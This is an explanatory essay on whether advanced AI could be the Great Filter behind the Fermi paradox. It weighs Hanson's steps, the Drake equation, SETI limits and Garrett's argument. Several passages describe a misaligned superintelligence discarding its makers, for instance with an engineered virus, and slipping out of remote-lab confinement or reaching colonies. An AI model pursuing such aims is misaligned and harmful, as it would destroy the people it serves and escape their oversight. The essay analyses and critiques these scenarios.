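# Could advanced AI be the Great Filter? How to judge the claim, and what AI's dual use has to do with it

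## The Great Silence, the Great Filter and dual-use technology

The Great Filter is the step, or set of steps, that stops nearly all matter from becoming a civilization that expands visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it in *The Great Filter* (1998) to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in a universe so old and so full of stars. Nobody knows where the filter lies. Most of the candidates are biological, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. Some writers place it in humanity's future instead, and a few think it is advanced artificial intelligence. A separate argument holds that AI is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge that makes it helpful also makes it destructive. If both claims are right, civilizations everywhere tend to destroy themselves with a technology they built because it was helpful.

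### Fermi's question and the silence

The puzzle goes back to a lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his companions where everybody was. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* collects letters from the three other people at the table, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. York and Teller both remembered that the question came out of nowhere and that everyone understood Fermi to mean extraterrestrials. York also remembered Fermi estimating the chance of an earthlike planet, of life on it, and of something like humans, as well as how long high technology was likely to last. Fermi concluded from these estimates that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times over. York recalled him suggesting that star travel might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last long enough to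 manage it. York called this last part of his memory hazy and advised Jones to discount it, so there is only weak evidence that the idea of a civilization ending itself is as old as Fermi's question.

In Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, the radio astronomer Robert Gray traces the argument that aliens do not exist to the astronomer Michael Hart in 1975 and the physicist Frank Tipler in 1980, rather than to Fermi. Hart reasoned that a spacefaring species would settle the whole galaxy, so the absence of settlers here means there are none. Tipler proposed doing this cheaply with a machine that flies to a star, copies itself from local material and sends the copies onward. Gray objects that nobody knows whether travel between stars is possible, and without that premise, the absence of settlers here does not contradict the existence of aliens elsewhere.

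The Great Silence is the fact that no one has found any sign of a civilization beyond Earth. Searchers look for technosignatures, signs of technology that a telescope could detect, such as radio signals or the waste heat of vast structures. The largest effort so far, Breakthrough Listen, started in 2015 with a commitment of $100 million over ten years. Its best-known candidate was a narrowband radio signal recorded while the Parkes telescope in Australia was pointed at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The team found similar signals when the telescope was pointed elsewhere and concluded that the source was human (MacMahon and Czech, 2026, *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*).

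Radio searches can miss faint signals, however. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for steady broadband emission from stars within about 326 light-years. Among the stars where natural flares would not confuse the result, he found one detection, against 1.3 expected by chance. But his typical upper limit on a star's emission was 400 million watts per hertz, and he cites an estimate of about 400 watts per hertz for Earth's present radio leakage. A civilization like ours today, orbiting one of those stars, could be a million times too faint to detect. The case for a Great Filter therefore depends much less on radio silence than on the absence of larger signs, such as rebuilt stars or visitors from elsewhere.

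### Hanson's nine steps

Hanson starts from how life behaves on Earth. It spreads into every niche it can reach, and a few willing colonists are enough even if everyone else stays at home. He expects the same of humanity's descendants, and gives them a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching, within a million years, a point where they expand outward at close to the speed of light. Such colonists would leave marks. They might surround stars with solar collectors, or take the stars apart for material. Astronomers nevertheless explain the planets, stars and galaxies they observe with lifeless physics alone. Hanson concludes that nothing in the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us has completed the following path:

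1. The right star system, including organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life, whose cells have internal compartments
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonization explosion

He does not claim that the list is complete. His main point is that biologists, astronomers and social scientists can each plausibly explain why the steps they study are not especially hard, but these explanations cannot all be true, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks.

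An early filter lies before humanity's present stage, and a late filter lies after it. The chance that a star system produces a visibly expanding civilization is the chance that it reaches humanity's stage multiplied by the chance of getting from there to visible expansion. Hanson puts this product at not much more than one in 10²², roughly one over the number of stars in the visible universe, so the weaker the early filter is, the stronger the late one must be. If one system in 10²⁰ reaches our stage, one in a hundred of those civilizations can go on to expand without contradicting what astronomers see. If one system in 10¹⁰ reaches it, only one in a trillion can.

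This reverses the usual attitude to discoveries in space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Where Are They?* (2008), hopes that probes will find Mars sterile. If life had arisen independently on two planets of one solar system, it would have to be common, and the early steps could no longer explain the silence. Fossils of a complex animal would be worse news than fossils of bacteria, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter. Hanson makes the same point about a radio message, which would show that many worlds get as far as transmitting and so leave more of the filter for later steps.

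The fossil record can only partly show how hard the early steps were. Hanson explains why with an example in which someone has an hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The hour almost always runs out first. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the two easiest locks take about as long as usual, but the other three take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the 100-hour lock looks no harder than the 10-hour one. Any species that studies its own history is looking at one of the rare successes, so a step that took a few hundred million years on Earth may have an expected time of billions or trillions of years.

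Hanson thinks most of the filter is probably biological. His sketch has about nine hard steps in the evolution of life, plus the luck of a suitable planet and the need to survive the near future. If each of these eleven steps lets through one case in a hundred, together they make up the full 10²². Even with most of the filter in the past, humanity would have about a one per cent chance of avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonization. Hanson also lists ways the problem might shrink, for example if interstellar travel is much harder than it seems or if large-scale engineering happens to leave starlight unchanged.

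### The Drake equation

Much of the writing on AI and the silence uses an older piece of arithmetic. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia:

N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The terms, as the SETI Institute's *SETI 101* defines them, are:

- N: the number of civilizations in the Milky Way whose electromagnetic emissions are detectable
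- R∗: the number of stars suitable for the development of intelligent life that form each year
- fp: the share of those stars that have planets
- ne: how many planets in each such system could support life
- fl: the share of those habitable planets where life actually starts
- fi: the share of living planets that go on to produce an intelligent species
- fc: the share of civilizations whose technology gives off signs that others could detect
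- L: the average number of years for which they produce such signs

Drake compared the calculation to estimating how many students attend a university by multiplying the number of freshmen who enter each year by the number of years each student stays. The first six factors on the right give the number of new detectable civilizations each year, and L is how long each one stays detectable. The Green Bank group guessed that about one new civilization appears each year. At that rate, the galaxy holds 10,000 detectable civilizations at any moment if each stays detectable for 10,000 years, but only 100 if each does so for a century.

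A late filter shortens L, the average time a civilization transmits, so writers who blame AI often put their case in terms of the Drake equation. But a small N, the number of civilizations transmitting now, only partly explains the Great Silence. If one new civilization arose each year, a billion would have arisen over the past billion years. A short average lifetime would explain why few are transmitting today, but one of the billion could still have lasted long enough to spread. The equation has no term for colonization. Hanson notes that its usual form also assumes that a civilization that disappears never returns. Anyone who wants to explain the Great Silence has to defend that assumption.

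### Dual use, and three routes to disaster

A technology is dual-use if the same knowledge, tool or skill can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms, is a clear example that predates AI. Engineers used it to understand how electrons move through silicon, which led to the semiconductors in every computer, and physicists used it to understand the atomic nucleus, which contributed to nuclear weapons. The people who developed the theory in the 1920s were trying to explain atoms and light, and they could not have published it for use in computers while withholding it from weapons research, because both relied on the same theory.

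Chipmaking and nuclear weapons overlap mostly in knowledge, though. A chip factory cannot make warheads, and a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort that governments can watch for. Two technologies can therefore share a theory while the dangerous one still has a choke point. It is harder to tell whether AI has one. Some writers, including the physicist Michael Nielsen, argue that benefit and danger come from the same deep understanding of the world.

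AI could cause disaster through misuse, accident or misalignment, and each has a parallel in Bostrom's list of threats to a whole civilization. In misuse, people intend harm and AI helps them cause it, for example by designing a pathogen. The parallel in Bostrom's list is wars and terrorist acts with powerful future weapons. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but an automated system fails in a way its operators did not foresee, perhaps by treating a false alarm as an attack. The parallel is a high-energy physics experiment that goes wrong. Bostrom also lists superintelligent AI with destructive goals, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task. Such a system might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend and would reject.

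The routes call for different precautions. Keeping dangerous tools from malicious people doesn't stop a system from pursuing its own goals, and making a system obedient doesn't stop a malicious owner from misusing it. The routes also leave different things behind. An engineered plague might leave no civilization, whereas a misaligned superintelligence that displaced its makers would still be there, with their factories and perhaps their rockets.

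### What AI would have to do to be the filter

A technology can be dangerous enough to end humanity and still explain nothing about the silence. Bostrom makes the point with asteroids and supervolcanoes: they may destroy many civilizations, but others will get lucky, and the lucky ones can go on to fill the galaxy. A good candidate, in his view, is a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always brings disaster. Together with Hanson's remarks on timing and recovery, that gives five tests for the claim that AI is the main filter:

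1. Nearly every civilization that reaches humanity's stage goes on to build advanced AI.
2. It builds that AI before it has spread too far for one disaster to reach all of it.
3. The AI proves fatal almost every time.
4. The ending is permanent.
5. The ending is silent: nothing left behind, living or machine, visibly expands.

To explain the Great Silence, AI would have to destroy civilizations very reliably, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. If a million civilizations build AI and it destroys 99 per cent of them, 10,000 remain. Bostrom estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, so any one of the 10,000 could have filled it long ago. Hanson makes the same objection to the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who held that civilizations either destroy themselves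 with nuclear weapons or outgrow the urge to expand. This may happen to some civilizations, but to account for much of the filter it would have to follow very reliably from situations like ours, and Hanson finds no reasons in their work to expect that. Anyone who argues that AI is the filter needs to give such reasons too.

Timing matters because a civilization is harder to destroy once it has spread out. Hanson observes that a devastating war would have to come before a civilization dispersed across the solar system, unless the war could destroy the Sun. AI might escape this limit because it could follow the colonists. But an AI that spread from star to star after its makers would itself be expanding, so it would fail the fifth test.

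A collapse caused by AI could be the Great Filter only if it left no one able to rebuild, or if those who rebuilt made the same fatal machine each time. A temporary collapse, like that of Rome or the Maya, would not be enough. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, and Bostrom points out that a species there could have failed a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago.

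To argue that AI is the Great Filter, one has to explain why machines able to defeat their makers would then stay put and leave the galaxy silent. This problem is unique, or nearly unique, to AI. A nuclear war, for example, leaves behind no agents with plans of their own. Hanson and Bostrom both expected machine intelligence to do the colonizing, as small self-reproducing craft that need no crew, and Hanson mentions this as a way for a civilization to outlive the ruin of its ecosystem.

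Dual use bears mainly on the first and third tests. The obvious objection to any technological filter is that civilizations differ, and some of them will be careful. If AI's benefits can be separated from its dangers, a careful civilization can use AI for medicine and science, avoid the dangerous uses, and go on to settle other star systems. A few such civilizations would be enough to defeat the explanation. If the benefits and dangers cannot be separated, caution helps much less. A careful civilization must then either accept both or give up both, and giving up both requires holding every competing group to the same restraint for as long as the civilization lasts. Even so, a civilization might live with a dangerous technology for a very long time, and it needs to survive only until its colonies can outlast the loss of the home world.

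## How much silence there is to explain

### Counting the filter in powers of ten

The size of the filter is easiest to count in powers of ten. If one star in 10²² gives rise to a visibly expanding civilization, the filter measures 22 powers. A step that lets through one case in a hundred contributes two, and the contributions of successive steps add up, so Hanson's eleven steps, at one in a hundred each, account for all 22. His 1 per cent chance that humanity survives the near future accounts for only two.

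Hanson also considers a much worse case, which he thinks possible though unlikely, in which only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological collapse. That accounts for 6 powers of ten and leaves 16 for everything earlier. The visible universe, with some 100 billion galaxies, would then produce about a million civilizations like ours, or one for every 100,000 galaxies. The Milky Way would probably contain no other civilization even if no disaster ever happened.

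| Civilizations at our stage that go on to expand | Powers of ten this supplies | Powers left for earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 21 |
| 1 in 100 (Hanson's sketch) | 2 | 20 |
| 1 in a million (his worse case) | 6 | 16 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 12 |
| 1 in 10²² | 22 | 0 |

The size of the filter depends on how far away a civilization could start and still have reached us by now. For the Milky Way alone, which has 100 billion stars, the filter is only 11 powers of ten, and a one-in-a-million survival rate would account for more than half of it. Hanson counts the whole visible universe because he expects colonists to cross between galaxies at close to the speed of light. Even if life arose only once per galaxy, he argues, we would still have to explain why nobody has arrived from the other galaxies. The filter could also be larger than 22 powers, because an even rarer path to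 expansion would leave the sky looking just as empty.

### Were the early steps hard?

Hanson's nine biological steps supply 18 of his 22 powers of ten. He thinks so many steps could be hard, even though none looks hard, because in the rare successes in his five-locks example, all the hard locks take about the same time to open.

Suppose a step has a small, constant chance f of happening in each unit of time, so the chance that it happens within a short time t is about f × t. For several such steps in a row, the probability of any particular set of durations is proportional to the product of their f values. That product does not depend on the durations, so every way of dividing the available time is equally likely, however hard the steps are. With n hard steps, the time splits on average into n + 1 equal parts, one for each step and one left over at the end.

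Hanson fits the fossil record with seven to nine hard steps of about 0.3 billion years each. A step that normally takes 30 billion years has about one chance in a hundred of happening in 0.3 billion years, which gives his factor of 100. In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (2026), Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra remark that "filter" is then a misleading name. Most planets would run out of time without anything blocking them.

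The model also bears on how much time Earth has left. The physicist Brandon Carter devised it in 1983 after noticing that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He reasoned that if intelligence normally evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the normal time matched the life of a star. He concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer than a star's life to evolve, and that we are one of the rare cases where it evolved early. Later models of Earth's climate give complex life only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, so humans arrived 70 to 80 per cent of the way through the available time. Because Carter's model divides that time into n + 1 equal parts, this fits two to four hard steps better than Hanson's seven to nine. Fewer steps could still supply 18 powers of ten, but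 each would have to be harder. With four steps, each could let through only about one case in 30,000.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) argues that there may have been no hard steps at all. It examines the five candidates most often proposed: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason to call these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but the first success may have prevented a second by filling the niche or changing the planet. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began. A step may also have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out without leaving a trace.

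An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily that could happen. Biologists long believed that only one lineage of complex cells, the ancestor of algae and plants, had ever turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of itself. *Paulinella* did much the same independently, 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

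Mills and colleagues attribute humanity's late arrival to conditions on Earth. The air held almost no oxygen for up to 52 per cent of the planet's history, and oxygen settled near its modern level only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of that history had passed. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us, but low oxygen is a plausible cause.

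They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. A lack of oxygen cannot explain the timing of the origin of life or of photosynthesis, because both came before there was oxygen in the air. If the rise of oxygen was itself a fluke, there was still a hard step, but it was geological rather than biological. They suggest settling the question with telescopes. If no step was hard, the atmospheres of Earth-like planets should commonly show the same stages that Earth's went through, including the oxygen-rich ones.

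This argument gives the strongest biological support to the claim that AI is the filter, since it could remove most of Hanson's 18 biological powers and leave a late filter to replace them. But other biologists and physicists still see hard steps. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose two, the genetic code and symbolic language. A genetic code is useless without machinery to read it, yet the instructions for building that machinery are written in the code, so the two have to emerge together. They argue that language poses a similar problem. Their proposal is a conjecture, similar to the pair of steps Carter suggested in 1983.

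### Multiplying ranges instead of best guesses

Experts' estimates for the early steps therefore differ by many powers of ten. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this ignorance is enough to make the silence unsurprising. They think the paradox comes from the usual way of using the Drake equation, which is to choose a single value for each factor and multiply. The astronomer Michael Garrett does this in his case for AI as the filter.

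In a toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each is set to its best guess of 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it holds none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which would make an empty galaxy almost impossible to explain.

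A computer can instead draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine, and repeat this many times. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up. In half of the draws the expected number is below about nine, and 21.45 per cent of the galaxies turn out empty. The only change is that the calculation now includes the uncertainty about each factor.

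Sandberg and colleagues then apply the method to the Drake equation. They give most factors a range spanning one to three powers of ten, while L, the lifetime of a detectable civilization, ranges from 100 to 10 billion years. The most uncertain factor is the share of habitable planets where life starts. Nobody knows how often chemistry produces life in a given volume of suitable material, how much of that material a young planet has, or how long the right conditions last. They put the combined uncertainty at 200 powers of ten or more. To avoid favouring their own conclusion, they centre their estimate on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

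"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a mean of 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, but a median of 0.32. As a check, the paper also randomly recombines other researchers' published guesses for each factor in the Drake equation. It then updates its own estimate to account for the failure to find other civilizations, which it models in several ways.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance we are alone in the visible universe |
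|---|---|---|
| Recombined guesses from the literature | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their ranges, given no signal from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their ranges, given no galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Their ranges, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

With a spread this wide, there is about one chance in three that the origin of life accounts for all 22 powers of ten by itself. The silence is also much stronger evidence against life starting easily than against civilizations lasting long. Taking it into account lowers the median estimate of the share of planets where life starts by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation used, but lowers the median estimate of a civilization's lifetime by a factor of two at most. The researchers conclude that the silence is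 only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. AI may still be extremely dangerous, but the evidence for that has to come from AI itself, since the silence adds little.

This argument depends almost entirely on the factor for the origin of life. If life starts on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, then even with every other factor at the bottom of its range, there would be one civilization for every ten million galaxies at any given time. That is at least a thousand in the visible universe, so the chance that we are alone in it would be almost zero. The method is also lopsided, because a share of planets cannot exceed one but can be arbitrarily close to zero. Extra uncertainty therefore mostly makes an empty universe more likely, even when it concerns additional ways life might begin, which ought to make life more common.

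These objections would be decisive if someone could show that life starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion about the future could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven powers of ten, or if the share of civilizations that become detectable turned out to be radically uncertain. Life's early appearance on Earth is weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on planets where life appeared in time to produce them. Nobody can yet calculate the rate at which life begins with a precision anywhere near seven powers of ten.

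### What the searches have ruled out

The newest radio limits are much weaker than the phrase "Great Silence" suggests. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) reports with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter that its searches could have detected. The limit comes from the rule that if n stars show nothing, the true share is probably below 3/n. It applies only to transmitters that beam towards Earth all the time. The limit is about four powers of ten below one such transmitter per star, so even if it held across a galaxy of 100 billion stars, about six million of them could still have one.

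Other searches have a shorter range. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) covers the whole sky at low radio frequencies, but some of the emitters it considers could be detected no farther away than the outer Solar System. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) reports finding no transmitter on 3I/ATLAS, an interstellar comet that passed through the Solar System.

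Timing makes radio contact even less likely. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) model planets that move at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a space age. We could have heard from a planet only if its signals reached Earth during the roughly 65 years we have been able to receive them. They estimate that leakage like Earth's carries a few light-years at best, so they assume stronger signals that carry hundreds. Even when habitable planets are common, the median chance that Earth would have heard something by now is under 42 per cent. If life usually needs about 4.5 billion years to reach a space age, as it did here, the chance is under 6 per cent. These results make the lack of signals easy to accept, but the model doesn't address why nobody has settled the galaxy.

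Waste heat is harder to hide than radio signals. A civilization that surrounds its star with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, must release the energy it collects as infrared radiation. *Project Hephaistos* (2026), a series of searches for such structures, examined about five million stars and found a handful of candidates, all small red stars with more infrared than expected. The project has since observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. Dust around a star can produce the same excess, so infrared is an ambiguous sign. Even if every candidate were a Dyson sphere, spheres bright enough to stand out in this way would be very rare.

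Searches of whole galaxies bear most directly on the filter. Sandberg and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilization using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. If those galaxies are about as large as ours, they contain about 10¹⁶ stars, and none of those stars had produced a civilization that took over its galaxy by the time the light left. That is direct evidence for about 16 powers of ten of the filter, compared with four from radio searches.

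The galaxy surveys would miss a civilization that had settled every star in a galaxy but used only a tenth of the light, though. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) notes that the earlier limits apply only to galaxies whose stars are completely enclosed, with the waste heat coming out at very low temperatures. Collectors must also cover at least 50 to 80 per cent of the starlight, because dusty galaxies look similar below that. The newer work looks for subtler changes, such as the unusual colours a galaxy would have if its inhabitants had enclosed only the dimmer stars.

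Astronomers have searched the Solar System less thoroughly than one might expect. Hanson takes it as a fact that nobody has substantially colonized it, and astronomers would probably have noticed anything as large as a dismantled planet, but they could have missed a small probe. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that astronomers have neglected the search for such probes, and that traces of mining on an asteroid would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon for unusual isotope ratios that a probe's nuclear reactor might have left behind.

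Some astronomers conclude that there is no paradox because the search has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues reply that this misses Hanson's point, since we would readily have detected the colonization explosion at the end of his list. They also describe how a civilization could survive indefinitely without such an explosion. If its population and its energy use per person both levelled off, it could live well on the equivalent of solar panels over less than a tenth of Earth's land, and we couldn't detect it with present telescopes. But this would explain the silence only if nearly every civilization levelled off in this way, which is as demanding a requirement as the one for the AI explanation.

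### What life on Mars would change

Bostrom hopes nobody discovers that life began independently on Mars. Such a discovery would bear on the origin of life, the least certain factor of all, but how much of the early filter it would remove depends on whose account is right. In Hanson's sketch, the origin of life is one hard step among nine, so the discovery would shrink the early filter by a factor of about 100. If Sandberg and colleagues are right that the origin of life is by far the most likely explanation for the silence, it would remove most of the reason to think we are alone.

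A sterile Mars would be much weaker evidence in the other direction. Even if life started on half of all planets that were once like Mars, the other half would be sterile, so one sterile planet cannot show that life is rare.

Nobody has confirmed past life on Mars. Hanson was writing soon after the 1996 announcement of possible traces of life in a Martian meteorite, but most researchers now attribute those traces to non-biological chemistry. The strongest candidate since then is a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in Jezero Crater. In September 2025 the rover's scientists reported that the rock contains organic carbon next to specks of two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. Microbes on Earth can produce both minerals, but so can chemistry without life, and NASA calls the find a potential biosignature. The sample is still on Mars, so the laboratories that could examine it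 properly don't have access to it.

Even a confirmed fossil would not show where Martian life came from. Rocks knocked loose by impacts have travelled between Mars and Earth, and Hanson points out that if they carried life too, we would know little more than we do now. A Martian microbe would weaken the case for an early filter only if it differed enough from life on Earth to rule out a shared ancestor, and fossils billions of years old may not preserve enough chemistry to tell.

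## The case that AI is the filter: Garrett and Bailey

If the early steps turn out to be easy, something later has to account for most of the filter. Garrett and Bailey have each argued at length that it is AI. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester who looks for technosignatures, works from the Drake equation and the speed at which technologies develop. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), written for intelligence analysts, Bailey, a data scientist at the National Intelligence University in the United States, starts from the principle that Earth is an ordinary planet.

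### Garrett's premises

Garrett needs three things to be true:

1. Other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way, and each develops AI, and later superintelligence, early in its technical history.
2. Superintelligence arrives before the civilization has a lasting presence on more than one planet.
3. AI destroys the civilization, either in a war or because a superintelligence has no use for its makers.

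If all three hold, a civilization transmits radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years.

He assumes the first premise and supports it with human experience. AI has reached nearly every area of work, and rival countries have reasons to adopt it before making it safe. He expects regulation to be very difficult, because countries have different priorities, some will bend the rules, and the technology changes faster than the law. This evidence comes from one planet, but other industrial societies would probably also build computers and find them useful.

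The second premise is that AI advances faster than spaceflight. Software can improve with few physical constraints, while spaceflight is limited by energy, the strength of materials, and the effects of space on living bodies. Garrett thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. He expects other civilizations to face the same gap.

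Garrett describes two scenarios for the third premise. In the first, rival groups turn AI into a weapon before it becomes superintelligent. Automated systems make decisions so fast that a conflict grows beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys people and AI alike. In the second, a superintelligence no longer depends on its makers, regards their use of space and energy as a nuisance, and could get rid of them by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, since a superintelligence would gain little from slow biological parts that need constant upkeep.

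AI could destroy a civilization in these ways, but to be the filter it would have to destroy almost every one, and Garrett argues for that only briefly. He thinks all technical civilizations will probably misjudge the effects of AI, because no earlier technology has changed so quickly. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an essay on a website about interstellar flight, objects that this "probable" reflects a human outlook, and that AI might turn out to be the greatest benefit humanity has ever had.

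### The sum

Garrett then puts his short lifetime into the Drake equation. The first three factors, which cover stars and planets, multiply to about 0.1 a year. For the product of the next three, which cover life, intelligence and technology, he adopts another 0.1, a value he calls highly optimistic. That leaves:

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

If technological civilizations last 100 to 200 years, one or two would be transmitting in the galaxy at any time. Radio telescopes cover only a small part of the sky at once, so astronomers would probably have missed them. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett puts the lifetime at under 100 years. He counts from 1960, when humans could first exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimate for the arrival of superintelligence.

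The result depends heavily on the second 0.1. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller, but he does not work out how they would affect his conclusion. The table shows their effect, with his other values unchanged.

| How often life and technology arise | New civilizations in 10 billion years | Transmitting now if L is 200 years | Transmitting now if L is 1 million years |
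|---|---|---|---|
| As often as Garrett assumes | 100 million | 2 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 times less often | 100,000 | 0.002 | 10 |
| A million times less often | 100 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |
| A billion times less often | 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00001 |

If life and intelligence together are a billion times rarer than Garrett assumes, the galaxy should have produced only a tenth of a civilization on average in its whole history. We would then expect silence even if every civilization lasted forever. A factor of a billion is not extreme in this debate, since Hanson's nine hard steps together give a factor of 10¹⁸.

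Even with Garrett's own values, the radio silence does not require short lifetimes. Margot's ten-year limit, extended to the whole galaxy, allows about six million transmitters aimed permanently at Earth. If one new civilization appeared every hundred years, each would have to transmit for 600 million years for six million to exist at once. The radio searches are therefore consistent with a lifetime of 200 years and with one of 600 million years. The figure of 100 to 200 years comes entirely from Garrett's expectations about AI.

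Even optimistic estimates of how often civilizations arise differ widely. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) make a similar calculation in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*. They start with a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for five billion years, and assume that every one produces a technological civilization once. A new civilization then appears every 5,000 years on average, so if there is never more than one at a time, the typical lifetime must be under about 5,000 years. Garrett's values produce civilizations fifty times as often. Rahvar and Rouhani call their figure an upper bound and point out that it rises if fewer planets produce civilizations. If only one in a thousand does, the bound becomes five million years.

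### A hundred million failures

Garrett's optimism about biology means that AI would have to eliminate far more civilizations. If one new civilization arises every hundred years, 100 million (10⁸) arise over ten billion years, or about one for every thousand stars. The total would be lower if the young galaxy had fewer suitable planets, but it would still be in the tens of millions. Emptying the Milky Way requires a reduction of 11 powers of ten. The early steps would account for only three, and AI would have to account for the other eight.

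Nearly all of those civilizations must therefore fail. If one in a million survived, 100 civilizations would have had the chance to fill the galaxy. A few survivors would also change the result of the calculation, because L is an average lifetime. If one civilization in a million lasted for a billion years, it would add 1,000 years to L, five times Garrett's highest figure.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018), a paper on the odds of survival in a dangerous universe, raises this problem for every version of the filter. It identifies no physical or biological hazard that would kill with nearly 100 per cent efficiency, at the same stage, on virtually every habitable planet. Even gamma-ray bursts, the stellar explosions it names as the closest candidate, may not be lethal enough. AI differs from these hazards because civilizations build it, so it could arrive at a similar stage everywhere. But the 100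 million civilizations would have had different bodies, politics and planets. Some might have had a habitable planet nearby and settled it before they built a computer. Garrett's second premise has to hold for nearly all of them, but his evidence for it is the order in which one species, humans, is developing its technology.

That order is less clear than it was in 2024, because AI and spaceflight now help each other. Garrett expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes AI companies' plans to put their computers in orbit. In June 2026 SpaceX presented a satellite for AI computing, and it intends to seek permission for up to a million of them. These are commercial ambitions, and a data centre in orbit is far from a settlement that could survive without Earth. Still, demand for AI is now paying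 for space industry, so the gap between AI and spaceflight may be narrower than Garrett assumed.

### Would other planets be a refuge?

Garrett wants humanity to regulate AI and to settle other planets quickly. He argues that if one settlement fell to a misaligned AI, the others could survive and learn from the failure. People could also study advanced AI at remote outposts without putting everyone at risk.

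This would help against a nuclear war, which need not affect other planets, or a plague, which could not cross space unless a ship carried it. Distance is much weaker protection against a superintelligence. Radio can carry software from Earth to Mars in minutes, and settlers who need machines to supply their air and power could hardly refuse all contact with AI. A reader of Centauri Dreams commented that if humans could work out how to reach a colony, superintelligent machines would get there before them. The remote laboratory has a similar weakness, because it relies on the environment to confine an AI system that is better suited to that environment than its keepers are.

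Garrett also writes that a civilization of machines would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the galaxy. Because nobody has detected a civilization spanning many stars, he infers that such civilizations are extremely rare or do not exist, and he counts this as further support for a filter that strikes within a few centuries. But AI is supposed to explain that absence. A superintelligence that killed its makers and survived would be well suited to colonizing the galaxy, so an empty galaxy is evidence against AI acting as the filter in this way.

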